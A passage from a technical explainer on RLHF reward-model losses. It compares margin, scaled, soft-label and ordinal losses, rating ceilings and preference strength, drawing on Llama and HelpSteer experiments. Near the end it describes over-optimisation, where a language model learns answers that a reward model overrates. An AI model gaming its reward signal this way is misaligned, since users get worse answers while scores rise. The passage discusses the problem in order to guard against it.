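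|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | σ(−d) | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| Margin | σ(3 − d) | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | 3 × σ(−d) | 1.50 | 0.054 |
| Soft label | 0.95 − σ(d) | 0.45 | −0.032 |
| Ordered categories | σ(3 − d) | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The scaled loss triples the pull at every gap, as if the dataset contained three copies of the comparison. The margin loss instead shifts the whole curve by 3, so a gap of 4 gets the pull that an ordinary comparison gets at a gap of 1. The scaled loss therefore pulls harder when the model has the order wrong or is undecided, and the margin loss pulls harder once the gap passes about 0.85.

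Soft labels limit the reward gap a model learns. With p = 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, and training shrinks larger gaps toward that value. This loss would therefore not preserve C's true lead of 4.4 over B in the running example.

The difference between the margin and scaled losses also matters when comparisons conflict. In the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, ambitious answers (worth 10 or 0) lose 60% of comparisons to plain ones (always worth 1), although they are better on average. Suppose the rater calls plain answers slightly better when they win, and ambitious answers much better when they win. Minimising each loss over many such comparisons gives these results:

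| Loss | Reward of plain answers minus reward of ambitious ones |
|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.41 |
| Margin | 0.40 |
| Scaled | −0.69 |

Only the scaled loss ranks the ambitious answers first, because it gives the 40% of preferences that are strong a total weight of 1.2 (0.4 × 3), twice the 0.6 (0.6 × 1) it gives the weak ones. With a margin loss, the gradient with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude per comparison, however strong the preference, so a minority of strong preferences can't outweigh a majority of weak ones in this way.

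The scale's upper limit becomes a problem again if the rater notices the merit of ambitious answers less often, say 20% of the time. Ambitious answers are then still worth 2 on average, twice as much as plain ones. But the strong preferences for ambitious answers have a total weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the weak preferences for plain answers have 0.8, so the scaled loss ranks plain answers first. The true lead in the strong cases is 9, and a weight of 9 would have given the right order. The rating scale can't record a lead that large because "much better" counts as 3, whereas willingness to pay has no upper limit.

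### What a tie at the top contributes

Suppose B and C both score 5, and the developer derives preference strength from the difference in scores. Lambert describes a margin calculated this way, where scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

| Loss | Effect of a 5–5 tie |
|---|---|
| Winner only | None, since the pair has no winner |
| Margin | None. If a direct comparison supplies a winner, the margin is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one |
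| Scaled | None. Even if a direct comparison supplies a winner, the weight is 0 |
| Soft label | With p at 0.5, moves the two rewards together |
| Ordered categories, on pairs | Moves the two rewards together, because the pair falls in the middle category |
| Ordered categories, on single scores | Moves both rewards above the top cut point, with no limit on the gap between them |
| Regression | Moves both rewards to 5 |

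A developer who adds direct comparisons to old ratings should use the comparisons to measure how strongly raters prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. If the strength still comes from the difference in ratings, the scaled loss gives zero weight to pairs with tied ratings, even when raters chose between them in the new comparisons.

Regression and pairwise category losses do more damage than losses that skip ties, because they teach the model that B and C, both rated 5, are equally good. If the tie category runs from −1 to 1, a reward gap of 4.4 produces a gradient of size 0.96 that narrows the gap. This is slightly stronger than the gradient that a margin of 3 produces to widen the gap when the rewards are equal. An ordinal loss on single scores fits the data better because it treats a 5 as "at least this good", so the model can still learn from other comparisons that C is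 better.

### Experiments up to 2024

In 2022, Anthropic used the eight-point preference scale mentioned earlier, but trained its reward models on which answer raters preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. Its public dataset, which many other developers later used, lists only a chosen and a rejected answer for each comparison.

Meta introduced the margin in 2023 for Llama 2, a family of chat models. Its raters chose among four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure", and eventually made over a million comparisons. Meta tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0), and measured how often the helpfulness reward model picked the answer that raters had preferred:

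| Stated preference | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain was largest for the clearest preferences, at only 1.6 points. Margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting the distribution into a high group and a low group. Meta warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such shifts.

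As Llama 2 improved over 14 batches of preference data, raters increasingly had to choose between two good answers, so the share of pairs in the weakest preference category rose sharply. A margin based on preference strength is less useful with such data.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. The company still collected preference strength, but used it to filter out pairs of similar answers. The remaining preferences are clear, but training ignores how clear they are, so a "better" and a "significantly better" count the same.

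HelpSteer2-Preference, whose raters both scored and compared the answers, provides the best comparison of losses from this period. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the right answer across 2,985 pairs.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winner only | 91.5% |
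| Margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Regression, then winner only | 92.7% |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0% |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7% |

Among the losses for comparisons, only the scaled loss benefited from preference strength. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pairs that the model ranks correctly but with a small gap between the two predicted rewards. At a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, so the margin loss can push a model away from predictions that were already correct. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3 at the same strength, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00.

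The table makes the result look more decisive than it is. In a test of this size, each figure has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used scores on RewardBench itself to choose which version of each model to report. The scaled loss raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.5% on difficult chat questions but lowered it from 97.9% to 96.0% on mathematics and coding.

The scores and the comparisons seem to contain different information. Training with the scaled loss after regression raised accuracy by 0.7 points when it used the real comparisons. When Wang and colleagues used pairs made from the helpfulness scores, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than with regression alone. Reversing the order, so that regression came after the scaled loss, gave only 92.2%. They think this is because Bradley-Terry rewards can range from about −35 to 5, while the regression step has to predict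 scores from 0 to 4.

Wang and colleagues also trained language models with DPO versions of the three comparison losses. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 52.8% for winner only, 52.6% for the margin and 52.9% for the scaled version, with uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way. So a loss that improved the reward model's accuracy made no measurable difference to the answers when used in DPO. They also ran reinforcement learning with two reward models, but these differed in both training data and loss, so the results don't show whether the choice of loss matters more in reinforcement learning.

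### Work since 2025

Nvidia has kept the scaled loss. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it on a new dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, citing the earlier result without repeating the test. They also criticise RewardBench, the benchmark used for that result. They argue that it contains artefacts, such as correct mathematical answers formatted differently from incorrect ones, and that leading models now score above 95% on it.

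The new dataset shows a difficulty with using preference strength as a weight. Raters can differ in how readily they call a preference strong, just as they can be strict or lenient with scores. Three of the dataset's four parts came from one contractor, whose raters most often called an answer "better". The multilingual part came from another contractor, whose raters gave far more hedged judgements. The prompts also differed, so the multilingual answers may have been closer in quality. But if the first contractor trained its raters to give firm judgements, the scaled loss gives their comparisons more weight for no good reason.

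Afsharrad and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison of the losses, training three smaller models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The next table shows the average of the six results on each benchmark. RM-Bench is a harder test in which the wrong answer often differs from the right one by only a small error.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
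| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Ordered categories | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six runs on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench. Its advantage in the Nvidia study may therefore depend partly on the benchmark. The version of the ordered-category method that uses the same cut points for preferences in either direction had the highest average score. It scored highest in 7 of the 12 runs, so its advantage was not consistent.

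Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair between the correct cut points, multiplying all the rewards and cut points by the same number greater than 1 always lowers this loss. In that case, training would increase them without limit, so they add a penalty on large cut points. The overall size of the rewards therefore depends partly on this penalty, which the developer chooses, as well as on the raters' judgments.

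*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the categories on the answers instead of on the gaps. Like the distributional reward models described earlier, its model predicts a chance for each possible rating of an answer. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then

P(A over B) = Σ P(A gets k) × P(B gets less than k), summed over all ratings k.

Suppose the model predicts that A is equally likely to get a 4 or a 5, and B a 3 or a 4. The chance that A gets the higher rating is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If the model instead gives A a 5 with probability 1, the chance rises to 1. Training always favours such shifts, so it moves the predicted ratings of preferred answers towards the top of the scale and those of rejected answers towards the bottom.

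A ceiling therefore appears in the model's output even though the raters only made comparisons. If two excellent answers both get the top rating, the formula gives neither any chance of winning, and only lowering one rating can separate them. The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" that confine an answer's rating to one part of the scale, but training still pushes good answers towards the top of their part. On three benchmarks other than RewardBench, these labels raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 68.5% to 68.9%. The method did well against other reward models, some of them larger, but those had different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bounded ratings.

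Researchers also disagree about whether weak preferences are worth training on. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues that they are, contrary to Meta's practice. Its training method gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model win rates about 6 percentage points higher than all the alternatives the paper tested.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The participants' "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer was "much better".

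This suggests a second explanation for the success of the scaled loss. Strong preferences may help because they are more reliable, whatever they reveal about the size of a difference. Wang and colleagues mention this advantage, noting that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences. Llama 2's results also fit this explanation, since even without margins, accuracy fell from 79.1% on the clearest pairs to 54.5% on the least clear. A developer could test the two explanations by having several raters repeat each comparison and weighting pairs by consistency alone. If that worked as well as weighting by stated strength, the gain would come from removing noise.

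### What pair accuracy misses

Nearly all these experiments judge a reward model by how often it prefers the right answer. That measure depends only on order. Consider two models that score the running example's answers:

| Answer | True value | First model's reward | Second model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| B | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| C | 9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Both models order all three pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But by the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, with τ = 1, training with the first model's rewards multiplies the odds of C against B by 81, while training with the second's multiplies them by only 1.1. An accuracy test can't detect that the second model has lost almost all of C's advantage over B.

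Errors have sizes too. Preferring the answer with a spelling mistake and preferring the dangerous medical advice each count as one error.

An experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues shows that RewardBench scores depend little on preference strength. They shifted every label in the training data by one level and trained again. Average accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the correct labels. They present this as robustness, because the learned cut points can absorb a systematic shift. It also means that a developer could record strength quite badly without seeing the problem in RewardBench scores.

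A more informative test is whether the model can predict the strength itself. Afsharrad and colleagues ran this test on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs with seven possible labels. For models trained with other losses, they fitted cut points after training to convert reward gaps into predicted labels.

| Training loss | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
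| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordered categories | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Random guessing among seven labels would be exactly right 14% of the time. The margin and scaled losses used preference strength in training, yet their reward gaps were a poor measure of it. Judging by their gradients, both losses keep widening the gap for slight preferences as well as strong ones, so a gap's final size may depend as much on how long training ran as on the rater's answer. Ordered categories did much better, though they still missed the exact label 70% of the time.

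Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the language model that results. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used three reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which started with an Arena-Hard score of 62.4%:

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | Arena-Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.8% |
| Trained on English data | 79.9% | 87.0% |
| Their earlier model | 70.7% | 80.7% |

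The most accurate reward model produced the weakest language model. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found something similar when it used two models to score answers for DPO training. The model with 84.0% accuracy on RewardBench produced results that were 1.4 points better on average than those from the model with 94.3%.

Lost information about preference strength might explain such reversals, but neither study shows that it does. Answer length is another possible explanation, because the English reward model favoured long answers more than the multilingual one did, and the language model that judged Arena-Hard may have favoured them too.

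### Do bounded scores distort reward models?

None of these studies compared a reward model trained on capped ratings with one trained on uncapped ratings of the same answers by the same raters. The case that bounded scores distort rewards therefore rests on mathematics and on less direct comparisons.

If B and C both receive the top score, a regression model that fits the scores perfectly must give them the same reward. How often this matters depends on how many responses in a dataset have the same score despite large differences between them.

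The nearest thing to a direct test is a further experiment by Wang and colleagues. They ran DPO once on HelpSteer2's real comparisons and once on pairs that they derived from its scores:

| Source of the pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Differences in helpfulness scores | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Starting model, without DPO | 38.1% | 55.7% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 is another benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, adjusting for length. The model trained on pairs built from scores did clearly worse on both benchmarks and ended up below its starting point. This is good evidence against building pairs from separate ratings, but weaker evidence about the ceiling, because direct comparisons also avoid rounding and the researchers had cleaned the comparisons more aggressively than the scores.

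Other findings only suggest distortion. Some models in the PEBS study, trained on coherence scores that were mostly at the maximum, predicted nearly the same reward for every answer. In the Nvidia study, a regression model trained on all five attributes, including coherence, did slightly worse than one trained on helpfulness alone (92.4% against 93.0%). Scores with little variation could have caused both results, but so could poorly chosen training settings or a conflict between the attributes.

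The main evidence against a harmful ceiling effect is that regression on ratings from 0 to 4 did as well as the best comparison loss. If the ceiling had hidden the order of many answers, regression should have done worse. However, HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores still had room at the top, and RewardBench could not have detected lost preference strength if the order of answers stayed the same. A ceiling therefore probably did little harm to the ranking of answers in that dataset, but its effect on the sizes of the rewards remains untested.

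### Bounding rewards on purpose

Bounding rewards can also be useful because it limits how much a language model can gain from any one of the reward model's mistakes. Lambert points out that a reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, so training against it is prone to over-optimisation. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and its reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

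Afsharrad and colleagues measured how large the mistakes can be. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one trained on ordered categories, and looked at the RewardBench pairs that each got wrong:

| | Bradley-Terry | Ordered categories |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 433 | 282 |
| Average lead of the wrong answer | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest lead | About 20 | Under 2.5 |

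With τ = 1, a reward lead of 20 for the worse answer would multiply its odds by about 485 million, while a lead of 2.5 would multiply them by about 12. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the penalty on cut points also limits the scale of the rewards. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 8 would also make that model's errors smaller, without changing how it ranks any answers. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale.

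A developer can get a similar effect by capping the reward after training, or by passing it through a curve such as σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of a typical answer. The curve lies between 0 and 1 and flattens as rewards grow. Raising the reward from 0 to 2 above r₀ adds 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 6 above r₀ adds only 0.016, so training does little to push the language model toward extreme scores. Unlike a hard cap, the curve also preserves the order of answers.

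Both have a drawback when the high reward is deserved. If a cap limits C's lead over B to 2.5, its odds rise by a factor of 12 instead of 81. Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how often very high rewards are mistakes, which is hard to know in advance. Such mistakes are probably more common when the language model's answers have moved far from those the reward model saw in training.

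Two studies mentioned earlier also used bounds. Chittepu and colleagues had to cap the margins in their method to keep training stable, and Oko, Ulichney and colleagues assumed clipped rewards in their analysis of RLHF. Neither group tested whether a cap prevents over-optimisation.

Unbounded rewards are not always harmful. The best reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference gave RewardBench answers rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning and raised their model's Arena-Hard score from 55.7% to 85.0%. The answers grew about 27% longer, which can be a sign of over-optimisation, but the model also did much better on a benchmark that adjusts for length. They kept the version from training step 95, and stopping early also limits over-optimisation. None of these experiments trained a language model on the same reward with and without a bound, so they can't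 show how much a bound would have helped.

A bound on the reward is also easier to undo than a ceiling in the ratings. If a cap turns out to be too low, the developer can raise it and train again, because the reward model's original estimates are still available. But raising the cap can't recover a difference between B and C if raters gave both a 5, so the developer has to ask the raters again.
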